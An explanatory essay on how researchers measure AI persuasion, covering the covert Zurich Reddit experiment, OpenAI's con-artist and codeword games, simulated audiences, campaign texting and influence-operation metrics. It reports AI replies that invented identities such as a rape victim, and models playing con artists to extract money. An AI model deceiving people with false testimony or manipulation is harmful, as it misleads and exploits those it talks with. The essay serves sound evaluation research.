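Many of the effects that people fear most from AI persuasion are hard to test directly. An experiment that talked a soldier into deserting, or a lonely person into giving up their friends, would harm the participant. Joining a violent group is so rare that even a large experiment might not include anyone who does it. A slow loss of trust in elections could take ten years to appear, by which time the AI model in the experiment would be obsolete. Effects on generals and government ministers are hard to test because they rarely take part in paid online studies.

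Researchers therefore measure something easier, or replace people with simulations, and hope the result predicts the outcome they care about. One team avoided stand-ins by experimenting on people who didn't know they were taking part.

### An experiment without consent

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds give the successful reply a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone.

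In the experiment summarised in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version was a copy of GPT-4o trained on replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

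| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members of the forum | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The random assignment covered only the three AI versions, so the comparison with humans is weaker. The human figure covers every direct reply to a post, including careless ones. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 still on the forum. If none of the missing posts had produced a delta, the AI average would fall from about 15 percent to about 7 percent, which is still more than twice the human rate.

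The AI also had an advantage over honest members because it could invent a life story. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity for itself in 43 percent of these comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. The deltas therefore measure the combined effect of argument and false testimony.

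The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told members in April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics" and rejected the idea that it was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members could still trust that they were talking with people. Losing that trust also harms members who never saw an AI comment, so asking each poster for consent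 would not have prevented the harm.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but described the risks as minimal and the findings as important. According to a university spokesperson quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, its ethics committee had told the team that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but such recommendations are not legally binding. Retraction Watch later reported that the team did not follow them and that the university's committees planned a stricter review process. The researchers decided not to publish.

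Linch argues that the study's unethical methods make it more realistic. The invented identities do, but that doesn't show the researchers had to work without consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The Zurich team could have asked members to join a study in which some replies over the next six months might come from AI and might contain false claims. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. Volunteers would probably have been more suspicious than usual, so the AI might have earned fewer deltas.

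### The arithmetic of rare outcomes

Suppose 2 percent of people commit some offence and a chatbot's warning would halve that to 1 percent. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, the number they need is roughly

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

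where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who offend without and with the warning, 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power.

from 2% to 1%: 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 per group

from 0.2% to 0.1%: 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.001² ≈ 23,500 per group

The warning halves offending in both cases, but a study needs ten times as many people when the offence is ten times rarer. Two groups of 23,500 would be more than four times the number of people who took part in Google DeepMind's whole project on manipulation. If each person talked with a chatbot for seven minutes, as in the petition experiments, the conversations would take about 5,500 hours.

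If half the participants ignore the chatbot, the share who offend falls only from 2 to 1.5 percent, and the study needs about 10,800 people per group instead of 2,300.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by recruiting people who are already likely to offend, as the studies of warnings on illegal searches did. The results then apply to that group, which may respond differently from people who have never considered the offence.

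### Testing many outcomes at once

Replacing one rare outcome with twenty common ones, such as anger, trust and willingness to share a post, makes a false positive more likely. At the usual threshold, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive when the chatbot has no effect. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The three common corrections all use p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose the experiment with transcription teams measured five outcomes and produced the p-values below. A dagger marks each threshold that the result meets.

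| Outcome | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 0.004 | 0.01† | 0.01† | 0.01† |
| Pages transcribed | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125† | 0.02† |
| Trust in teammates | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03† |
| Expected success | 0.035 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04† |
| Mood | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value, compares each one with 0.05 divided by the number of tests remaining, and stops at the first failure. Both keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5 percent, and Holm's method never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests, and accepts every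 result up to the last one that passes. It allows some false positives but, when the tests are independent, keeps their expected share of the reported effects at or below 5 percent.

A developer screening a model for possible dangers might reasonably choose Benjamini–Hochberg and then retest the findings, because a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm. Holm's method suits a researcher who wants to state publicly that a model lowers morale. All the corrections make real effects harder to detect. With five outcomes and Bonferroni's method, the study in the first example would need about 3,450 people per group instead of 2,300. Naming a single main outcome in advance avoids this increase.

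### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate outcome is one that researchers measure because the outcome they care about is harder to observe. It is valid when a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome they care about. A correlation between the two outcomes across individuals isn't enough to show this.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes volunteers attend fewer sessions, and they use the volunteers' ratings of the cause, from 0 to 10, as a surrogate. Each cell in this invented table gives a volunteer's rating, then the number of sessions they attended.

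| Chatbot | Least keen volunteer | Middle volunteer | Keenest volunteer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses a neutral subject | 4, 6 | 6, 8 | 8, 10 | 6, 8 |
| Criticises the cause | 2, 6 | 4, 8 | 6, 10 | 4, 8 |
| Claims that teammates are about to quit | 4, 3 | 6, 5 | 8, 7 | 6, 5 |

Within each row, a volunteer who rates the cause one point higher attends one more session, so ratings and attendance are perfectly correlated across individuals. Yet the chatbot that criticises the cause lowers ratings by two points without affecting attendance, and the one that talks about teammates reduces attendance by three sessions without affecting ratings. Someone who relied on the ratings would therefore stop the chatbot that has no effect on attendance and approve the one that reduces it.

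This can happen because another factor, such as a volunteer's free time, may affect both ratings and attendance. A chatbot can change someone's opinion of the cause without giving them more free time. To check a surrogate, researchers need to test many treatments and measure how each one affects both the surrogate and the outcome. The petition experiments did this for attitudes and signatures and found no clear link between the two effects.

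A surrogate that is valid for one purpose may fail for another. If it exaggerates every effect by the same factor, it can still identify the more dangerous of two models, but it can't show how much harm either would do.

### Asking raters which argument is better

OpenAI also used r/ChangeMyView, but without posting there. The *o3-mini system card*, published in early 2025, described a test in which models wrote replies to old posts, and human evaluators gave 3,000 scores, from 1 to 5, for the persuasiveness of these replies and those by forum members. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, meaning that a random reply from the model had an 80 to 90 percent chance of outscoring a random human reply. These models are long out of date, but the method is simple enough that people may still use it for quick comparisons.

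The evaluators judged arguments about other people's opinions, so their scores don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers could check the method by having evaluators score old human replies without knowing which had earned deltas, then seeing whether the replies with deltas scored higher.

Linch makes a different comparison. In a similar OpenAI test, GPT-4o reached about the 78th percentile, while the generic AI in the Zurich experiment reached the 98th. Linch takes this as some evidence that ordinary tests understate what models can do. But the two percentiles measure different things. The Zurich team ranked the AI's success rate among the success rates of individual members who had posted at least 30 comments. By OpenAI's definition, counting ties as half, the generic AI's percentile would be

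0.168 × 0.973 + ½ × (0.168 × 0.027 + 0.832 × 0.973) ≈ 0.57

The same result is at the 98th percentile by one definition and the 57th by the other, because most replies earn no delta and most comparisons end in a tie. The gap between 78 and 98 is not evidence about whether OpenAI's test was too pessimistic.

### Games between models

OpenAI also had models try to manipulate other models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100 and should use it rationally. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", without saying it first. The first model wins only if GPT-4o can't guess the word afterwards.

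A version of o3-mini without safety measures obtained a payment in 79 percent of 1,000 MakeMePay conversations but collected only 9 percent of the available money, or about $11 per payment. Among the models in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, GPT-4.5 obtained payments most often, in 57 percent of conversations, partly because it learned to ask for "just $2 or $3". Deep research, OpenAI's model for investigating questions, collected more money, with 21 percent of the available total. The ranking therefore depends on whether small payments matter as much as large ones. They might to a fraudster who wants a victim's card details, but not to one who only wants the cash.

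In MakeMeSay, GPT-4.5 won 72 percent of games and deep research won 24 percent, so a model can be good at one game and poor at the other. MakeMePay results also depend on both a model's skill and its willingness to play a con artist, which safety training may reduce. Models don't refuse to play MakeMeSay, so its results are easier to interpret as a measure of skill.

The target in both games was GPT-4o, not a person. GPT-4o had nothing to lose by handing over imaginary money, so these results could reflect its weaknesses as much as the other model's skill. Researchers could test MakeMePay by giving people a real bonus and checking whether the models that get the most money from GPT-4o also get the most from people. OpenAI said in the GPT-4.5 system card that it was reconsidering its approach because real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated exposure.

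### Language models as the audience

A simulated person costs almost nothing, can't be harmed, and can take part in the same experiment a thousand times. But it can stand in for a human audience only if it responds to persuasion as humans do.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of human replies from r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, both replies answered the same post but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply would change their mind. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

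kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Half the replies had earned deltas, so chance agreement was 50 percent. The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the real posters about 59 percent of the time, for a chance-corrected score of (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178. The worst, GPT-4o-mini, scored 0.079.

People also find it hard to predict what will change a stranger's mind, so a low score doesn't prove that models are worse at it than human judges. A stand-in can be wrong about individuals if its errors cancel out on average, but here they didn't. On the same replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered that it would change its mind about 80 percent of the time, and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent. Real posters were also more persuaded by replies that used different words from their own post, while the models favoured replies that used similar ones. Averaging several models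 won't solve this, because they agreed with one another more than with people.

A simulated person also needs the right starting opinion. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), every model failed to reproduce the initial views of the people it was imitating. Simulated opinion changes stopped differing significantly from human ones only when the researchers supplied realistic starting views. Researchers can survey ordinary adults for these views, but not enemy soldiers or foreign ministers, who are among the people they would most like to simulate.

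Simulated people may also be too alike. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which reviews ways of validating simulations, describes a comparison with 3,200 real participants from 16 identity groups. According to the comparison's title, models can "flatten" such groups. This lack of variation is a particular problem for rare outcomes. If one person in a thousand would respond to a message with violence, a simulation that reproduces only typical members of a group will never include that person.

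### Tracing beliefs through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic target, first recording how people's beliefs change during a conversation. Participants talked with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" and rated their agreement after each of its messages. In an analysis of 84 conversations, 44 people's ratings hardly changed. The other 40 people's ratings changed a lot early on and then went part of the way back, a pattern that surveys given only before and after the conversation would have missed.

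The simulated target represents a person's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, someone who becomes more convinced that short videos harm attention also becomes more likely to believe that social media make people stupid. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into arguments and estimates which beliefs each one supports. Fixed rules then update the probabilities, and a language model writes the target's reply.

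The researchers compared this Bayesian target with ordinary language models told to play a person. One "persuader" only repeated at every turn that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary simulated person moved 0.076 further in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments, while the Bayesian target moved 0.069 less. In one case, the ordinary simulated person went from 3 to 92 percent agreement on government censorship of the internet after hearing only that the claim was false, although GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it.

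The choice of target also changed which persuader looked best. Among six persuaders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the one that only repeated the claim came second with the ordinary simulated person and last with the Bayesian target. A company that trained a model against the ordinary simulated person could therefore end up rewarding repetition.

It is less certain that the Bayesian target behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 gave its conversations an average of 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulation, but this is only one language model's rating of another's output. In a small comparison with individual people on a single claim, all the simulations had almost the same prediction error (0.143 to 0.145), and real people were slightly worse at predicting each other (0.151). A target that always gives an average answer can have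 a smaller error than a randomly chosen person, because people differ from the average and from one another, so the simulations' lower error isn't evidence that they are more humanlike than real people.

### A target that can't be charmed

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a persuasion target that no human resembles. They wanted a task that was impossible to do well without theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people know and want.

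In their game, a persuader wants the target to choose proposal A out of three. The target starts out preferring C, and would prefer B if it knew everything. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knows and values. In one version the persuader can see this information, and in the other it has to ask. The target was a bot that answered questions honestly and always chose the best proposal given what it knew, so flattery and emotional appeals had no effect.

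| Persuader | Success when it could see what the bot knew and valued | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Humans | 22% | 29% |

Revealing facts at random would have succeeded at most about 7.5 percent of the time. When o3 had to ask questions, it asked fewer than the human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts.

The researchers then replaced the bot with human targets, who acted on assigned preferences in one experiment and on their own in another. o3 did better than the human persuaders, but its lead was significant only when it could see what the target knew and valued. When that information was hidden, the human persuaders no longer had the large advantage they had shown with the bot. People can respond to confident or fluent arguments that would have no effect on the bot, and they may volunteer what they want. They also make mistakes, and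 in the experiment with assigned preferences the researchers had to exclude 182 of the 366 completed games because the target had not chosen the best proposal before the conversation.

The bot is a good test of whether a persuader can find out what someone wants and plan around it. But a developer who used it as a stand-in for human targets would have concluded that o3 was much less persuasive than human persuaders whenever it lacked information about the target.

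### Simulated social networks

Other researchers simulate whole audiences. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 1,000 artificial users with invented ages, jobs and interests. Fixed rules determined when they read, posted or shared, and Gemini wrote their posts. The researchers gave an attacker control of 4 to 45 percent of the accounts and ran each set-up five times. They measured changes in belief separately from reach, which is the share of ordinary users who saw at least one of the attacker's messages.

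| Attacker's strategy | Reach | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new story | Above 80% only with about 30% of accounts | Raised agreement mainly when the attacker had many accounts |
| Amplify a popular story | Usually above 80%, even with 4% of accounts | Small |
| Reply to a popular story with a competing one | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Largest |

Separating reach from belief is useful because an operation can reach almost everyone and persuade hardly anyone. The ranking of strategies is much less reliable. The first strategy dealt with immigration, the second with relations between China, Europe and the United States, and the third with the war in Ukraine, so the differences in results may come from the subjects rather than the strategies. Even without an attacker, agreement fell for the immigration story and rose for the other two.

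The artificial users' beliefs are Gemini's answers about what such a person would think after reading certain posts. The researchers asked five questions, divided each set of answers by its total, and calculated how much the resulting pattern changed. If all five answers doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, their main score would show no change. Their graphs of average agreement would show the increase.

Buitrago López and colleagues did not compare the results with real people, but they call for future simulations to be calibrated against real operations. Until someone does that, the simulation can suggest strategies worth studying but can't show which would work on a real platform.

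### Validating a stand-in for morale, trust or deterrence

A stand-in for morale must be checked against a real loss of effort, which the transcription teams could provide at low risk. Researchers might test 20 chatbots, ranging from encouraging to discouraging, on real teams and then on simulated ones. If the simulation is valid, the chatbots that most reduce simulated attendance should also most reduce real attendance. The researchers should then predict the effects of ten new chatbots before testing them on people, because it is easy to adjust a simulation until it fits results already known. One of the chatbots should only repeat that the work is pointless, since ordinary language models may overreact to repetition.

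For trust, the comparison should include what people do as well as what they say. In the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment, the AI quiz lowered stated trust in the newspaper but increased visits to its website, so a simulation that perfectly reproduced the survey answers would have wrongly predicted fewer visits. To validate a stand-in, researchers could show people several messages about a source and test whether the stand-in predicts both how often they use the source over the following months and whether their estimates of its error rate become more accurate.

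To study deterrence, researchers need an offence that people really commit but that does little damage. They could let participants report their own quiz scores, pay them for each correct answer they report, and warn some of them that a check is likely. Comparing how much each group overclaims would show how well different warnings work, and the warnings should rank in the same order of effectiveness in a simulated group. Researchers could get consent for possible hidden checks without revealing what the study is about.

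Success with small sums wouldn't prove that the simulation can predict a burglary, let alone a war. Researchers could run the quiz with prizes of £1, £10 and £100 to see whether the predictions get worse as the stakes rise. If they do, there is little reason to trust the simulation at stakes above £100. Even if they don't, using it for a military crisis assumes that a general deciding whether to attack responds to threats in much the same way as someone deciding whether to cheat for £100.

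## From one conversation to a whole population

An experiment measures how much a conversation changes the people who have it. A campaign cares about everyone it tries to reach, and most of them never reply. Suppose a campaign texts a million people about a petition and 1 percent of them talk with its chatbot. If the chatbot raises signing by 19.7 percentage points among those who talk, as in the second petition study, then

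people who talk = 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

extra signatures = 10,000 × 0.197 = 1,970

effect on everyone contacted = 1,970 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The effect on the whole group is about a hundred times smaller than in the experiment, although the chatbot is just as persuasive.

The true figure could be higher if the people who answer a text are sympathisers who only need a push, or lower if they would have signed anyway. The text may also affect people who don't answer. If it annoys the other 990,000 people enough to lower signing among them by 0.2 percentage points, the campaign loses 1,980 signatures, slightly more than it gained. An experiment in which everyone talks to the chatbot can't detect that loss.

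Opponents can also cancel the effect. If a rival campaign's chatbot talks 1,970 other people out of signing, the total stays the same. Both chatbots would look powerful in an experiment, and if either campaign stopped using its own, the total would shift in the other's favor.

### The persuasion rate

Economists often compare messages that reached different shares of their audiences by calculating a persuasion rate, a measure from DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*. It is meant to give the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted without it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, write it as

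f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

- *yT* and *yC* are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action.
- *eT* and *eC* are the shares of each group who receive the message. Some people in the control group may hear it from another source.
- *y0* is the share who would act if nobody received the message, so 1 − y0 is the share left to persuade. Researchers who can't observe y0 use yC instead.

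Suppose a campaign's leaflets raise turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10 percent of the treatment group received a leaflet, and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent.

Suppose 20 percent of people in the petition example would sign without any conversation. In the experiment, where everyone in the treatment group talks, the persuasion rate is 100 × 0.197 / (1 × 0.8), or about 25 percent. In the text campaign, it is 100 × 0.00197 / (0.01 × 0.8), also about 25 percent. The formula removes the difference in reach, so a high persuasion rate doesn't imply a large effect on the population.

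The rate also depends heavily on estimates of who received the message. Fox News joined local cable systems at different times, which let DellaVigna and Kaplan compare towns with and without it. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns that had the channel by the 2000 election. This implies Fox News persuaded 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the researchers measured the audience. Their follow-up chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, gives a main estimate of 4 to 8 percent.

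A deeper problem is that the people a message reaches differ from those it doesn't. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate as a result. Suppose 10 percent of people talk to a chatbot when it contacts them. None of these people would have signed without the conversation, but 60 percent sign after it. Half of the people who don't talk to the chatbot sign anyway.

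control group: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 45%

treatment group: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%

f = 100 × 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.55) ≈ 109%

The formula gives an impossible rate of 109 percent because it divides the effect on people who talk by the share of the whole population left to persuade. The true rate among people who talk is 60 percent. For the whole population, the experiment shows only that the rate is at least 0.06 / 0.55, or 11 percent, because nobody knows how those who didn't talk would have responded to a conversation.

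### Who talks to an AI canvasser

In most experiments, researchers pay participants for their attention. Participants in the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland came from online gig-work platforms, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). A campaign, by contrast, has to start with a message that the recipient can ignore.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs AI text conversations, sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 American midterm elections and had over 35,000 conversations (CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts. KIOS's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) gives a higher figure. It reports that 5 to 10 percent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts.

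The two figures may be compatible, because one counts texts and the other counts people. If each voter received five texts, 3 million texts would reach 600,000 people, and 35,000 conversations would be a reply rate of about 6 percent. Multiplying the KIOS percentages puts the share of people who have a long conversation between 0.5 and 2 percent. The 1 percent in the petition example is therefore realistic, although firms that sell these conversations have a reason to report high engagement.

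Campaign chatbots also write much less than the models in most experiments. Tom Carroll, who runs the texting company Convos, told KIOS that the era of the long political text is over. His company's bots start with a sentence, an introduction and a question. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to writing at human length and speed. A campaign that keeps its texts short enough to read may be giving up much of the AI's advantage over people.

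Using chatbots to persuade voters would still save money. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A million dollars would then persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. The difference could decide a close race, but it is modest for a technology that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

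Knowing that a canvasser is an AI may not put people off replying, at least at first. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The canvasser was described at random as a human or an AI, and as either offering information or openly trying to persuade. Whether the canvasser was human or AI barely affected willingness to take part, which changed by 0.02 points in the United States and −0.03 in Britain on a seven-point scale. Openly trying to persuade lowered willingness by 0.23 points in Britain and 0.18 in the United States, though the US result narrowly missed statistical significance.

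The AI did harm the campaign in other ways. It raised people's intention to avoid future contact by 0.38 points in the United States and 0.50 in Britain, and worsened their view of the organisation by about half a point in both countries. A campaign that looked only at this week's replies would miss these effects.

Participants were reacting to a description of a text rather than a real one. Their average willingness was between 3.5 and 4 out of 7, which is weak evidence of how many people would reply if a text arrived while they were busy. The descriptions also clearly stated that the canvasser was an AI, but most American states don't require campaigns to tell voters this.

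### The 2026 dispute over real-world influence

Between September and November 2026, three writers argued that AI's success at persuasion in experiments had not led, or would not easily lead, to influence in the world. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of AI's effects in the world than to the limited experimental evidence. Tadepalli (2026) goes furthest, concluding in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the world outside them.

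Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. They lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than their polls.

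This is weak evidence about chatbots, because the experiments in which AI outperformed experts tested conversations rather than advertisements made with AI. The Republican defeat also doesn't show how the party would have done without the advertisements. Polls taken after the advertisements began would already include some of their effect, and polls can miss by four points for many other reasons.

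The expected effect is also too small to find this way. If 1 percent of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot, and it moves their votes by a generous 10 percentage points, the result shifts by 0.1 points. A four-point polling error would hide that shift. Given how few people reply, we should therefore expect no visible swing, based on the experiments.

Tadepalli's explanation is consistent with this. Experiments are "easy-mode persuasion", in which volunteers agree to long conversations and trust the AI by default. Tadepalli also suspects that participants don't hold their views very strongly. The American election experiment offers some support for this, since most people already had firm opinions of the candidates and the shifts were smaller. But there is good evidence only that few people listen to a chatbot, not that it can't persuade those who do.

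Covert influence is harder to judge. Tadepalli points out that OpenAI's first report on influence operations using its models covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience. But the report could include only operations that OpenAI had caught, and those that blend in are less likely to be caught. Fewer people are now looking for them, because three American agencies have cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign operations with companies, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Some operations may therefore have succeeded without being detected, but the difficulty of detecting them isn't evidence that any did.

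Campaigns are also still learning to use the technology. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that many. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage". Results from the first election in which many campaigns tried AI canvassing may therefore not predict its effects in later elections.

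Experiments may understate what models can do, as Linch argues, but for text canvassing this matters less than the reply rate. In the petition example, doubling the effect per conversation would raise the effect on the population from 0.2 to 0.4 points, while getting ten times as many people to talk would raise it to 2 points.

People are most likely to engage more when they start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, warned that a chatbot might still select information that favours what a voter already thinks, leaving the voter more confident but no better informed.

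Suppose 20 percent of a million voters consult an assistant, and it moves their votes by 1 percentage point in one direction. That is 2,000 votes, slightly more than the number of signatures gained by the far more persuasive petition chatbot. Nobody has to pay for the voters' attention, and a before-and-after study of campaign texts would miss the effect.

### Grading influence operations

An influence operation is an organised effort, at least partly covert, to affect public debate or decisions. Outsiders rarely know what an operation was trying to achieve, and its audience hears about the same subjects from many other sources. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) therefore proposes measuring how far an operation's message spreads instead of how many minds it changes.

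| Category | How far the message spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | A pro-Chinese spam network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| Three | Spreads among communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
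| Four | Reaches mainstream media | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Gains support from celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | Leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chairwoman resigned |

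The scale improves on counting views. News outlets reported that 126 million Americans could have seen Facebook posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts. That figure doesn't show how often each person saw the posts or what they thought of them. Researchers can at least tell whether a message has spread beyond the operation's own accounts by looking for the moment when real users, journalists or politicians pick it up.

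Nimmo warns that the categories describe potential impact. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns to one of them. That puts the operation in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. An operation can also drop to a lower category, as this one later did.

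The scale works poorly for operations that don't need a large audience. Suppose 20 fake accounts spend a year befriending the volunteers in one party's local Facebook group, then persuade 50 of them to stay at home during the campaign. This operation is in Category One because its content didn't spread beyond the group, while a spam network that posts on three platforms and persuades nobody ranks higher, in Category Two.

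Anthropic found a real operation of this kind in April 2025. A business was using Claude to run fake social media personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic said the Breakout Scale needed to be supplemented with ways to assess how well operations build relationships and join communities.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes such a framework. It adds three things to consider: conversations between individuals and AI, integration into communities, and information inherent to the models. The third could matter if, for example, propagandists filled the web with text that later models learned from. The paper also aims to assess how much AI adds to an operation's abilities.

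Relationships are harder to observe than reposts because many develop in private messages. A researcher who finds the 20 fake accounts could count how many real members replied to them and for how long. To show that the fake accounts kept volunteers at home, the researcher would also need to know what happened in similar groups without them.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian influence operation, left unusually good records. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from partisan websites word for word. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media, and sometimes published the model's notes by mistake. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles from before and after the change.

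The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They had no similar site without AI for comparison, and they acknowledge that other changes inside the operation could have contributed.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site covered a wider range of topics, with their score for topic diversity rising from 0.29 to 0.45. But the score averages the mix of topics within each article, so a site that covered a hundred subjects in a hundred separate articles could score close to zero. The wider range of sources is better evidence, because AI could add the operation's slant to articles that lacked it.

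To test whether the articles had become less effective, the researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site about equally credible. The operation could therefore publish much more without an obvious loss of quality.

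The researchers measured what DC Weekly published, not who read it, so the study doesn't show that the site influenced 2.4 times as many people. That would require readership to grow as fast as output. But output can matter even if nobody believes the articles. Some operations try to flood a discussion so that people struggle to find anything else. DC Weekly's ordinary articles also camouflaged its invented stories.

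Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one of those stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. This is Category Five by Nimmo's definitions. It shows that operations using AI can reach a real audience, though this one used AI mainly to make the site look like a newspaper, and it is unknown how much AI contributed to the story's success.

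### What an election experiment would need

The reply rates from Vector Political have no control group. They show how many voters talked with a chatbot, but not whether any of them voted differently.

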